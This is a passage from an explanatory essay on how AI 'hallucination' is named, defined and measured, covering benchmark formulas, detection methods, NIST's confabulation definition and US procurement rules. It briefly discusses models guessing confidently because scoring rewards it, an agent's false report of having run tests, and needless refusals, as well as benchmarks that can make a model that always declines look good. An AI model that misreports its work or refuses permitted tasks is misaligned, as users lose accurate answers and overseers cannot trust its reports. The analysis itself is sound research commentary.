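"Fabrication" suits an invented citation very well, and it makes no reference to perception or memory. But it can suggest fraud, since a scientist who fabricates data is guilty of misconduct. *Confabulation* prefers its own term partly for this reason. "Fabrication" is also narrower than "hallucination" as most people use it. An assistant that copies a wrong year from a web page has given a false answer but hasn't fabricated anything. The narrower meaning helps a researcher who wants to study invented content,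 but it would leave a newspaper without a word for the other errors.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Nanna Inie, a researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, would probably reject "fabrication" too. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), they deny that these systems can "make up" facts or make "mistakes", since both treat software as a person. Five months later, in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), they published a list of substitutes that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "probabilistic automation", "chatbot" with "conversation simulator" and "hallucination" with "undesirable output".

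They argue that the software perceives nothing and produces all its text in the same probabilistic way, so the difference between desirable and undesirable output exists only for the people who interpret it. The phrase they chose does not imply that the software has a mind, and it raises the question of who finds the output undesirable.

The term "undesirable output" is too broad. It covers needless refusals, dull poems and pages that repeat "thank you", and a patient might even apply it to a correct but unwelcome diagnosis. "Hallucination" is already vague about what to compare an output with, and "undesirable output" is vaguer. Plain descriptions such as "false" or "not supported by the article" avoid anthropomorphism just as well and are more informative.

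The claim that there is no fundamental difference in how the system produces true and false outputs is also questionable. The procedure for choosing tokens is the same, but Farquhar and colleagues could often tell the two apart from the model's outputs alone, without checking any facts, so developers can often detect some difference.

The four terms classify outputs quite differently. In this table, "confabulation" has the meaning that Farquhar and colleagues gave it.

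| Output | Confabulation? | Fabrication? | Bullshit? | Undesirable output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented article, different each time the user asks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same invented article every time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The 10% myth, repeated every time | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A needless refusal | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The correct year for the *Titanic* | No | No | Yes | Usually not |

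### Does "hallucination" serve the industry's interests?

Some critics think that companies favour "hallucination" because it excuses their products. In an essay that Pearson quotes, the journalist Naomi Klein writes that the "architects and boosters" of generative AI have settled on the term for their machines' errors, and argues that it feeds the industry's "most cherished mythology". The media scholars Förster and Skop argue that technology companies use the metaphor to humanise their models and deflect responsibility. United Nations University objects that the word presents a predictable failure of a particular design as an almost charming quirk.

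The charge combines three claims: that the word makes errors seem more forgivable or the software more humanlike, that companies benefit from this, and that they adopted the word for that reason.

Pearson accepts that the word "hallucination" has been useful to people promoting AI but doubts the third claim, because computer scientists were using the word in the 1980s, long before there was a chatbot industry to protect. Pearson suspects that promoters are taking advantage of a word that was already in use, and admits that confirmation bias must have been part of why Klein's essay was so satisfying.

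One passage might support Klein. In the 2018 paper on translation, Agarwal and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, warned that hallucinations could make users lose trust in a system or give them false confidence in a bad translation. Pearson notices that lost trust comes first in that sentence. But this is weak evidence, because researchers who chose a word to protect users' trust would be unlikely to pick one for a symptom of mental illness and then warn that the symptom destroys trust.

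Pearson's history shows that companies didn't invent the word to excuse themselves. Förster and Skop's claim is about how companies use the word now, so the history doesn't refute it. A company could adopt an old word innocently and keep it because it is convenient. Showing this would require evidence of companies' motives, such as internal discussions of alternative terms, which none of these arguments includes. Facebook's 2021 definition admitted to confident errors, so it did little to excuse the company.

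It's also not obvious that "hallucination" makes the software look better, since a hospital wouldn't let a doctor who hallucinated keep seeing patients. Finding out whether the word makes readers more forgiving or more alarmed requires an experiment.

### Does the label affect trust or blame?

No published experiment seems to have compared the word "hallucination" with "error", "confabulation" or any other label while keeping everything else the same. The closest evidence is about humanlike language in general.

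Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mention "hallucination" as an example of the language that worries critics. They asked people in the United States for their views on AI, gave them seven or eight pages of articles to read, and then asked again. Some read about language models and others about recommendation systems. Each set of articles came in two versions with the same content. For example, where one version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

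Some questions were about blame. In one scenario, a restaurant's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours and a customer arrives to find the restaurant closed. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by how responsible each was. Other topics included safety testing, loss of control over AI, and whether AI would replace doctors and teachers.

The humanlike wording made little or no difference. When the results for the two technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, including all three measures of responsibility, and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the evidence still favoured no effect on the developer's responsibility but was inconclusive for the user's and the AI system's.

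To check that a single reading could change people's minds, the researchers gave another group articles about the dangers of AI. Of the 815 people in the final sample, 97 were in this group. Their views of AI's effect on society became much more negative and they lost some confidence in safety testing, so the experiment could detect changes of opinion on those subjects. But these articles didn't noticeably change how people ranked the responsibility of users or developers either. Opinions about blame may be hard to shift in one session, in which case the experiment is weaker evidence about blame than about the other subjects.

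Hou and colleagues also warn that they measured only immediate effects. People come across the word "hallucination" repeatedly over several years, so small effects might add up. A single striking word might also have an effect that a general change of style doesn't.

Despite this, critics often describe the effects as established. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) is fairly careful, saying that humanlike language in policy "can" shift perceived agency away from developers and institutions. Bender and Inie go further, writing that such language promotes misplaced trust and over-reliance. Yet both co-authored a 2024 paper on an experiment in which, as Hou and colleagues report, humanlike descriptions did not affect participants' trust in an AI system.

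## How definitions change the hallucination rate that is reported

The choice of definition clearly changes the reported hallucination rate, though no experiment has yet shown whether the word "hallucination" changes how people judge a model. If a model answers 100 questions, researchers can report its hallucination rate as 25%, 30%, 33% or 75% while agreeing about every answer. Similarly, Whisper's rate changed depending on whether loops counted as hallucinations, and the ranking of summarisers changed depending on whether benign additions counted. Questions with short factual answers show the problem most clearly, because people can usually agree on which answers are right.

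### What researchers count

For *AI Hallucinations* (2024), Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta searched fourteen databases for work published between January 2013 and October 2023. They found 333 definitions of hallucination in language models among 3,753 records. Of these, 88 came from papers about academic work and 82 from papers about health. Hardly any came from outside computer science before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

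Definitions conflict even within one field. Three papers on translation define a hallucination as "fluent but irrelevant", "fluent but inadequate" and "abnormal and unrelated" respectively. Some definitions could not be used to count hallucinations. According to Maleki and colleagues, a 2023 paper on investment portfolios by Romanko and colleagues defines hallucination as text that lacks "a solid conceptual framework", which could describe a true sentence as well as a false one.

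A Google Scholar search returned about 17,000 results, so the researchers kept only the 89 that contained exact phrases such as "AI hallucination". This filter probably favoured general discussions over technical work, and only four of the 333 definitions are about translation. The researchers also used ChatGPT 3.5 to summarise the definitions in each field, so the list of definitions is better evidence than the summaries.

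In the same year, Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues examined 103 papers and surveyed 171 practitioners. They found, according to Kim and colleagues, that the share of papers that define "hallucination" had fallen steadily since 2021.

Instructions also vary for human annotators, who are supposed to be the most reliable judges of hallucination. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 studies from 2019 to 2024 in which people looked for hallucinations in text. Most had annotators compare the output with its source. Only seven used outside knowledge, 11 didn't make clear what to compare the output with, and five didn't define hallucination. In 27 cases the researchers didn't report how well their annotators agreed. Only two reported low agreement, and Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that others found it but left it out.

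Kim and colleagues took a narrower sample, the 91 papers about text with "hallucination" in the title that appeared at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. They sorted the papers by definition:

| What the paper counts as a hallucination | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A confident or plausible error | 35% |
| Any factual error, whether or not it is confident | 40% |
| Output unfaithful to its source | 21% |
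| Output inconsistent with itself | 4% |

What researchers usually mean by "hallucination" differs between the two reviews, largely because they sampled different research. Faithfulness to the source is the usual standard in the review of studies with human annotators, but a minority view in the review by Kim and colleagues. Nearly half of the studies in the first review were about summaries, which always have a source, while Kim and colleagues included general machine learning conferences.

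Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Of these, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. The sample is small, and people who answer a survey about definitions may care more about them than most researchers do. Still, their answers are more believable because most of them weren't defending their own practice.

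### One hundred answers and four rates

Suppose a model receives 100 factual questions and responds as follows:

- 60 answers are correct.
- 25 answers are wrong, and the model states them as fact.
- 5 answers are wrong but hedged, such as "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1913."
- 10 responses are "I don't know."

| What the researcher calculates | Sum | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Confident errors as a share of all questions | 25 ÷ 100 | 25% |
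| All errors as a share of all questions | 30 ÷ 100 | 30% |
| All errors as a share of the questions the model tried to answer | 30 ÷ 90 | 33% |
| All errors as a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly | 30 ÷ 40 | 75% |

Each rate is useful. The 25% is how often a user gets a false answer without any warning. The 33% is how often the model is wrong when it offers an answer. The 75% is how often the model, when it can't supply the right answer, gives a wrong one instead of admitting that it doesn't know. But a newspaper that reported this as "the model hallucinates 75% of the time" would badly mislead its readers, since the model answered 60 of the 100 questions correctly.

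The rates can also move in different directions when a model changes. If a new version correctly answered the ten questions the old one declined and was otherwise identical, it would have 70 correct answers and the same 30 errors. The 25% and 30% rates would stay the same, and the 33% rate would fall to 30%. The 75% rate would rise to 100%, because the new version would give a wrong answer to every question it didn't get right. A developer who watched only that rate would think the model had become much worse.

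### The formulas that benchmarks use

SimpleQA is a collection of short factual questions. When OpenAI reported results on it in 2025, it called the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly the "rate of hallucination". This formula gives 30% in the example. The lower half of this table applies the other formulas to the same SimpleQA results.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
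| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| **Errors ÷ all questions** | 26% | 75% |
| **Errors ÷ questions attempted** | 54% | 76% |
| **Errors ÷ questions not answered correctly** | 33% | 99% |

By OpenAI's formula, o4-mini hallucinated almost three times as often as the newer model. The difference is much smaller among the questions that each model tried to answer, where o4-mini was wrong 76% of the time and the newer model 54%. Both comparisons are fair, because the newer model gave far fewer wrong answers overall but still got more than half of its answers wrong.

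*KGHaluBench* (2026) leaves abstentions out of the denominator, as in the 33% formula. It tests what models know about the entities in a knowledge graph, which is a database of things and the relations between them. An automatic filter first rejects any response that doesn't broadly fit the description of the entity, and the benchmark calculates

rejected responses ÷ (all responses − abstentions)

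It then checks particular facts in the responses that passed and reports the share of those facts that are wrong as a separate rate. If a model described a chemist as a painter, the response would presumably fail the filter. If it only got the chemist's year of birth wrong, the error would count in the second rate but not the first. Comparing the first rate with a SimpleQA score would therefore mean comparing different errors as well as different denominators.

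Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use the formula that gives 75%. Their benchmark has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They tell each model to answer only if it is confident, and another model grades the answers:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (partly correct + incorrect + not attempted)

"Not attempted" is only for responses that give no answer, so a hedged wrong answer should count as incorrect. Partly correct answers, such as "25" when the right figure is 24.8, are added to the denominator but not the numerator. If a grader decided that five of the 60 correct answers in the example were only partly correct, the rate would fall from 75% to 67%, even though the model would have done worse.

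The main score on this benchmark is the Omniscience Index, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, with 36% of its answers correct, so about 31% must have been incorrect. The same kind of arithmetic gives the other rates for several models (the last column leaves out partly correct answers):

| Model | Correct | Errors ÷ questions not answered correctly | Errors ÷ all questions | Errors ÷ correct and incorrect answers |
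|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate by two formulas and the highest by the third. It evidently declined many questions, which kept its errors down, but when it answered, it was wrong more often than right. Jackson and colleagues class it as a reliable model with little knowledge and think it may suit systems that can look things up. That seems sensible, because such a system can run a search whenever the model declines. The last column matters more to someone who has no search tool and acts on whatever the model answers.

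These results are from November 2025, and developers have since released newer models. The reversal can still happen with any two models when one declines to answer much more often than the other.

Benchmarks can also differ in what they check answers against. Jackson and colleagues take the correct answers for *AA-Omniscience* from authoritative publications. They contrast this with *HalluLens*, which in principle measures hallucination against a model's training data. If a model repeats an outdated figure from its training data, the answer is an error in *AA-Omniscience* but arguably not a hallucination by *HalluLens*'s definition.

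### Why models guess

OpenAI's o4-mini answered 99% of the SimpleQA questions and got three quarters of them wrong. In a 2025 paper, OpenAI says models guess instead of declining to answer because of pretraining and how researchers score them afterwards.

The argument about pretraining starts with an easier task than writing. Suppose someone mixes equal numbers of valid and false statements and uses a model to sort them, accepting each statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability. If the model often accepts false statements, it must give them a substantial probability, so it will also tend to write them. The researchers prove that, for a well-calibrated model and a subject with many possible falsehoods,

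error rate in writing ≥ about 2 × error rate in sorting

So a model that would misclassify 10% of the statements should make errors in at least about 20% of what it writes, even if everything in the training data is true.

Birthdays, which follow no pattern, are a bad case, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The researchers show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear only once matters because it is a good guide to how many don't appear at all. (Alan Turing devised this method of estimation.)

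The paper treats a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, but its proof also covers output that is not grounded in the training data. The researchers assume that the training data contains no errors, so no falsehood could be grounded in it. Real training data does contain errors, and a model can repeat them, as with the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. Such output is a hallucination under the first definition but not under the second.

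Hallucination is still not inevitable in a finished product. A program could avoid it entirely by using a calculator and a list of questions and answers, and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Later training should reduce errors, but the researchers think the usual scoring makes that harder.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

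*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

Declining to answer scores 0, so the model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that guesses will score about ten points, while one that declines will score none.

A penalty for errors changes this. If each wrong answer costs *k* points, the expected score for answering is

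*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). To make it worthwhile to answer only above a chosen level of confidence *t*, the tester sets *k* ÷ (1 + *k*) equal to *t*, which gives

*k* = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

The last column of this table applies the penalty to the model in the 100-answer example.

| Confidence needed (*t*) | Penalty for each error | Total score for 60 correct and 30 wrong |
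|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −30 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −210 |

(OpenAI's paper lists a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) A model that declined every question would score 0 and beat the example model in the last two rows. This comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI wants testers to state the threshold in each question, and a model that knew it would lose nine points for an error could decline more often.

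The researchers want to add these penalties to the tests that developers already compete on, instead of creating more tests for hallucination. Of the ten popular benchmarks they looked at, nine use right-or-wrong scoring and give no credit for "I don't know". In the exception, WildBench, models grade responses on a scale from 1 to 10, but saying "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair response that contains a hallucination.

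### How far the scoring argument goes

The algebra is right, but it shows only what a model should do to maximise its score, not that scoring is the main reason real models guess. Showing that would take an experiment, such as training two copies of a model that differ only in the penalty for errors, and the paper doesn't include one. Scoring probably does encourage guessing, but OpenAI's own figures suggest that developers can make a model more careful without waiting for benchmarks to change. Its gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the SimpleQA questions at a time when most popular benchmarks gave no credit for declining.

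Right-or-wrong scoring also explains guessing better than it explains confidence. If a grader accepts "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1912," the hedged answer earns the same point as "It was 1912," so a model could get the best possible score while hedging every doubtful answer. Those answers wouldn't be hallucinations under a definition that requires confidence, even when they were wrong. The argument therefore explains the 30% in the example better than the 25%.

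The right penalty is also hard to choose. Ideally it would reflect the harm an error does, but OpenAI considers this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the product and the user. It argues that even a somewhat arbitrary threshold is fair if the instructions state it. *AA-Omniscience* uses a penalty of 1, which makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, but its instructions tell models to answer if they are confident without stating that threshold. A model that answers only above 90% confidence will score lower than one that answers above 51%. With any fixed penalty, a slightly wrong date also loses as many points as a dangerously wrong dose of medicine. OpenAI acknowledges that its framework does not account for such differences.

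Penalties for wrong answers can also make models that decline to answer look too good. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that never answered would have scored 0 on their index and come fourth out of 36. None of the models they tested came close to that, and even the one that answered least often attempted 42% of the questions. But the calculation shows why an index of this kind should be reported with the model's accuracy, much as an agent's hallucination rate should be reported with its success rate.

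### Asking the same question in other words

Penalties treat all wrong answers alike. Kim and colleagues want to separate them by cause, and their method is to ask again. They take a question that a model failed to answer correctly and put it to the model in other wordings, with different instructions and with different settings for choosing words. None of these changes adds any information. The results decide the label:

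- **Semantic illusion:** at least one version of the question gets a correct answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no version gets a correct answer, but the model admits uncertainty in at least one.
- **Confabulation:** every version gets a confident wrong answer.

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the story is about Noah. By this test, the inconsistent answers about sotorasib would be semantic illusions, although Farquhar and colleagues call them confabulations.

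Kim and colleagues tried the test on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with questions from SimpleQA and a trivia collection. The labels stabilized after about ten rewordings. They then used the labels to examine 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Seven of these rely on signs of uncertainty, such as disagreement between repeated answers. The table shows how those seven performed, first when the instructions only asked for an answer and then when they invited the model to say "I don't know".

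| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hallucination score (0 to 1), no invitation | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Share missed, no invitation | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Average hallucination score, with invitation | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Share missed, with invitation | 50% | 36% | 31% |

The detectors gave their highest scores to expressed uncertainty and missed it least often, although it isn't a hallucination by this definition. A detector's published success rate could therefore mislead people who rely on it, because the detector could get a good result by flagging "I'm not sure", which readers can see for themselves, while missing many of the confident errors that readers wouldn't notice without help.

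The size of the effect is uncertain, however. Results varied widely across the seven methods, with standard deviations of about 0.2 for the scores and more than 20 percentage points for the shares missed. Without the invitation, only 2% of the failed questions had the uncertainty label, so the first two figures in the last column are based on few examples.

Distinguishing between the two kinds of hallucination seems useful for correcting them. The same seven methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations. The test may guarantee this result, because it defines a confabulation as an error that rewording can't fix. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods never saw the rewordings, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't use rewording at all.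 But questions that a model gets wrong every time are probably harder in general, which would explain some of the gap even if the two kinds of error were not fundamentally different.

A correct answer can also come from luck. If a model knows nothing about a subject but has a 5% chance of guessing right each time, it has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one correct answer in ten independent attempts, which is enough for the label "semantic illusion". For a typical question with that label, Gemma answered only 17% of 30 rewordings correctly and Llama 13%. These correct answers may reflect knowledge that the model can't reliably use, or they may be guesses. A stricter rule, such as requiring several correct answers, would reclassify some semantic illusions as confabulations.

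### When the labels and the definition disagree

Kim and colleagues recommend defining a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, which gives a rate of 25% in the 100-answer example. Their test can give a different rate because it labels the question rather than the model's original response.

If the model first replies "I don't know" but answers one of the rewordings correctly, the question counts as a semantic illusion, and so as a hallucination, even though the original reply contained no false claim. But if the model first gives a confident wrong answer, never answers correctly and admits uncertainty once, the question gets the uncertainty label and doesn't count as a hallucination.

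In the example, the model didn't answer 40 questions correctly. All 40 would count as hallucinations if the model answered each one correctly once in later attempts. None would count if it never answered any of them correctly but admitted uncertainty about each at least once. The hallucination rate for the same 100 original answers could therefore be anything from 0% to 40%.

The experiment shows how much this can matter. Here are the labels for the failed questions with ten rewordings of each:

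| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty | Hallucinations in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% | 98% |
| With an added invitation to say "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% | 68% |

Adding the invitation as one more way of asking lowers the share of failures counted as hallucinations from 98% to 68%, even though the replies to the original questions don't change. The model can evidently admit uncertainty when encouraged, but the drop is less informative about the original replies, most of which were presumably still confident and wrong. Researchers who want to know what users see should label the original reply first and use the rewordings only to investigate its cause.

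### One definition with three settings

Liu and colleagues take a different approach. They don't choose between the existing definitions but offer a general form, which they believe covers all of them once an evaluator has filled in three parts:

- The **reference world**, *W*, fixes what is true. It can be a document, a database, the state of a computer program or the facts of the real world.
- The **view**, *V*, is the part of that world that the model can see when it answers.
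- The **conflict policy**, *P*, decides which information wins when two pieces disagree.

The evaluator breaks the model's output *y* into separate claims. For an input *x*, a function *T* then labels each claim *c* as true, false or unknown:

*y* hallucinates if *T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim *c* in *y*

In their Sherlock Holmes case, the passage gives his address as 221B Baker Street and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real one. The view is the same for everyone, but the other parts can differ:

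| What decides the truth | "Holmes is fictional" | "Holmes has no real address" | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage alone | Unknown | False | Yes |
| The real world, which overrides the passage | True | True | No |

Researchers who disagree about this reply can all accept the whole table, because they were never arguing about what the model had done.

The choice of row still depends on what the user needs. Someone who asks where Sherlock Holmes lives almost certainly wants to hear "Baker Street", but if the passage were an advertisement that called a medicine harmless, it would be better to check the answer against the real world.

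Evaluators who choose the same row, and so share a reference, view and policy, can still disagree about what a sentence means. One who relies on the passage alone might read it as a sentence about a story. Living on Baker Street in a story is compatible with having no address in reality, so the reply wouldn't contradict the passage and wouldn't be a hallucination. Liu and colleagues accept that extracting claims involves choices of this kind and ask evaluators to show how they extracted them.

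The label "unknown" causes more trouble because it excludes extrinsic additions to a summary, just as it excluded the invented population of Freedonia. These additions were most of what Maynez and colleagues counted. To reproduce their rates, an evaluator has to notice that the definition needs an added rule that the source is complete, so that anything missing from it is false. Liu and colleagues describe the source as complete in their own summarisation example. Adding the rule changes the rate by more than 50 percentage points for PtGen, one of the systems that Maynez and colleagues tested.

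For open questions, no evaluator has a complete description of the world. Liu and colleagues suggest using a limited reference, such as a copy of Wikipedia from a particular day, and judging whether answers are consistent with it. This is practical and makes results easier to reproduce, but it turns a test of factuality into a test of faithfulness to a source the evaluator chose.

Finally, the definition determines which outputs count as hallucinations, but not the total they are divided by to get a rate. In the 100-answer example, Liu and colleagues would count the 25 confident errors and set aside the five vague hedges. Even if two researchers agreed on the reference, the view, the conflict policy and the label for every answer, one could divide by all 100 questions and report 25%, while the other divided by the 40 questions that did not get a correct answer and reported 63%.

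## What AI standards and laws say about hallucination

Researchers can each report hallucination rates using their own definitions and denominators, but people who write standards and laws have to choose for everyone. Most of them have left either the definition or the method of testing unspecified. NIST, the US standards agency, published a detailed definition of hallucination in 2024 but recommends almost no specific tests for it. The US government's rules for buying language models require truthful answers but don't require any test of truthfulness. The EU's AI Act requires some systems to be accurate but never uses the word "hallucination".

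An official text can miss a failure because of a gap in its definition of hallucination or in its tests. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant summarises a patient's record and leaves out a penicillin allergy. If the text defines hallucination as a false statement, the omission doesn't count, however thorough the testing. If the definition includes omissions but the only test is to check citations, the omission counts but the test won't find it.

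### NIST's definition of confabulation

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1, 2024), a voluntary guide to generative AI, describes twelve risks, from data privacy to help with making weapons. One is "confabulation", which NIST notes that people colloquially call "hallucinations" or "fabrications".

It defines the term twice. The short definition, in the list of risks, covers "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. The longer one adds output that diverges from "the prompts or other input" or contradicts earlier output in the same context.

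| Part of the definition | Reference | Must the output be confident? | Example from a hospital assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident falsehood | The facts of the world | Yes | It gives ten times the correct dose of a common drug |
| Divergence from the input | The prompt or other input | Not stated | The record lists a penicillin allergy, and the summary reads "no known allergies" |
| Self-contradiction | Earlier statements in the same context | Not stated | The patient is 62 in one paragraph and 26 in another |

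The longer definition therefore includes failures of factuality, faithfulness and consistency, which researchers usually study separately. This suits a guide for organisations that use AI in many ways, but the three criteria can conflict. When a model summarises the article that misdates the *Titanic*, the longer definition counts the summary as a confabulation whether it confidently repeats the wrong year or corrects it, while the short definition counts only the repetition. Liu and colleagues recommend ranking the references, but NIST doesn't, so an evaluator has to decide which error matters more.

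Read literally, the definition also counts some corrections as confabulations. If the assistant writes that a patient is 26 and then corrects the age to 62, the second statement contradicts the first. NIST surely didn't intend to include such cases, but a program that looks for contradictions would flag them.

The word "diverge" is the vaguest part. A summary that reads "no known allergies" clearly diverges from a record that lists an allergy. It is less clear whether a summary diverges if it omits the allergy, since every summary leaves things out. The same question arises when a summary adds a true detail missing from its source, such as Marie Curie's birth in Warsaw.

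NIST's examples of hallucination include invented citations, a faulty summary of patient information that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis, plausible reasoning in support of a wrong answer, and a model's false claim to be human. The last example shows that a system's false claims about itself can count, so an agent's false report that it ran some tests presumably would too.

A footnote adds that non-factual content can be desirable in images, audio and video. Baker and Kanade's hallucinated faces would fit that exception, although non-factual detail might be undesirable if police used such a face to identify someone.

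### What changed after the April 2024 draft

NIST's draft of April 2024 already had all three parts, but NIST changed the wording before publishing the final version in July.

The draft's wording, which referred to divergence from the "source input", was better than the final version's "prompts or other input". "Source input" suggests a document to summarise or translate, whereas prompts can include instructions. If a user asks for three sentences and gets five, the output arguably diverges from the prompt. Confabulation then overlaps with failure to follow instructions, which Liu and colleagues keep separate from hallucination.

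NIST also added the condition that users "may be misled or deceived" to the short definition. This condition probably excludes a page that repeats "thank you" to the end, because hardly anyone would be misled by it. The longer definition has no such condition.

The wording about the cause also changed. The draft said confabulations were not "an inherent flaw of language models themselves" and attributed them to pretraining models to predict the next word. The final version calls them "a natural result of the way generative models are designed". This is less reassuring, though the explanation is much the same.

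The most important changes for measurement were in the suggested actions. NIST cut the tables of actions from about 52 pages to 35, removing several that dealt with rates. In one, NIST had suggested that organisations measure and document the "prevalence of erroneous GAI [generative AI] output content" through field tests or randomised experiments. In another, it had suggested that they document how often harms occurred and how severe they were. NIST hadn't labelled either action as a response to confabulation, but the first came closest to a request for a hallucination rate.

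One change went the other way. The draft suggested comparing a system's "content provenance" (the record of where its content came from) with known correct data. The final version suggests comparing the output itself with that data.

### Eighteen actions and one specific check

The final guide contains 212 suggested actions, each labelled with the risks it addresses. Eighteen carry the label "confabulation". They fall into these groups:

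| What the organisation does | Number of actions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluates the system or its tests in general | 6 | Consider benchmark results when choosing a model to adapt |
| Monitors the system and records problems | 5 | Track reported errors and near misses |
| Sets limits and procedures | 3 | Set minimum performance thresholds for approving a release |
| Studies the model's workings or uses synthetic data | 2 | Document which parts of an input influenced the output |
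| Informs users | 1 | Document interactions with the system for users in advance |
| Checks a particular feature of the output | 1 | Review and verify sources and citations |

Only the last action specifies what to look for in an answer. It mainly tests for confident falsehoods, such as an invented journal article. It can also test for divergence from the input if the system cites a document the user supplied. None of the 18 actions involves comparing a system's statements with one another, so there is no specific test for self-contradiction, although the definition includes it.

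Even the citation check is open to interpretation. One reviewer could confirm only that an article exists, while another could read it to see whether it supports the claim. If the assistant cites a real article about penicillin to support a claim about aspirin, only the reviewer who reads the article will find the error.

Two more direct checks have a different label, "information integrity". One compares output with "known ground truth data", and the other uses fact-checking techniques. Both test for false content, but an organisation that searched the guide only for "confabulation" would miss them. A reader can get around this labelling fault by going through all the tables.

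The guide says little about confabulation, partly because NIST's working group concentrated on governance, content provenance, testing before release and incident disclosure. The suggested actions mainly address those topics. Many of them involve tracing where content came from, but knowing that an AI system wrote a sentence doesn't help a reader decide whether it is true.

The guide also lets each organisation set its own thresholds. Suppose a company won't release a model with a hallucination rate above 30%. The model in the earlier 100-answer example would pass if the company divided its errors by all the questions but fail if it divided them by only the questions attempted, and the guide allows either calculation.

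Perhaps the most useful of the 18 suggested actions, though also one of the most abstract, is for organisations to examine the errors in their own measurements and ask whether each metric captures "the desired concept". One score isn't enough to measure confabulation. SimpleQA, for example, tests short factual answers, so it can't show whether a model summarises faithfully or contradicts itself in a long conversation.

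NIST had a reasonable excuse for not naming metrics. It calls the science of measuring AI immature and warns against drawing conclusions from anecdotes or from exams designed for people. A benchmark chosen in July 2024 would probably look dated by now. But NIST could have asked organisations to publish their definition and denominator with every hallucination rate, which would not have tied anyone to a particular benchmark.

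NIST wrote the guide under an executive order from President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, among other subjects, from its broader AI risk framework. That instruction doesn't affect the definition of confabulation, which doesn't use the word "misinformation".

### The US government's duty of truthfulness

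The rules for federal purchases are stricter, but they don't mention hallucination or confabulation. Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, told US agencies how to carry out an executive order on the language models they buy. His memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), sets out two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

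Under the truth-seeking principle, models must be truthful when a user asks for factual information or analysis. They must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

The last requirement treats confidence differently from most definitions of hallucination. In NIST's short definition, confidence is part of what makes a false statement a confabulation, but under the memo, unjustified confidence can be a fault even in a true statement. Suppose historians have conflicting evidence about where a battle took place, and a model names one site without qualification. If the model is right, it hasn't hallucinated under any of the factuality definitions discussed so far, but it has still failed to acknowledge the uncertainty.

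The principle covers only requests for facts or analysis, so untrue sentences in fiction don't break it. It is harder to apply to summaries. The memo gives the example of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents and suggests that truth-seeking will probably matter more for it than neutrality. But the memo doesn't specify whether a truthful summary should match the incident log or what actually happened, so if the log contains a wrong date, it is unclear whether the summary should repeat the date or correct it.

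The duty falls on federal agencies, which must write it into their contracts with suppliers. Here is what an agency has to request from a supplier and what it can add:

| Every agency must request | An agency may also request |
|---|---|
| An acceptable use policy | Steps in training that affect "factuality and grounding" |
| A document describing the model, the system or its data | Instructions on how the model should respond to incomplete or contradictory information |
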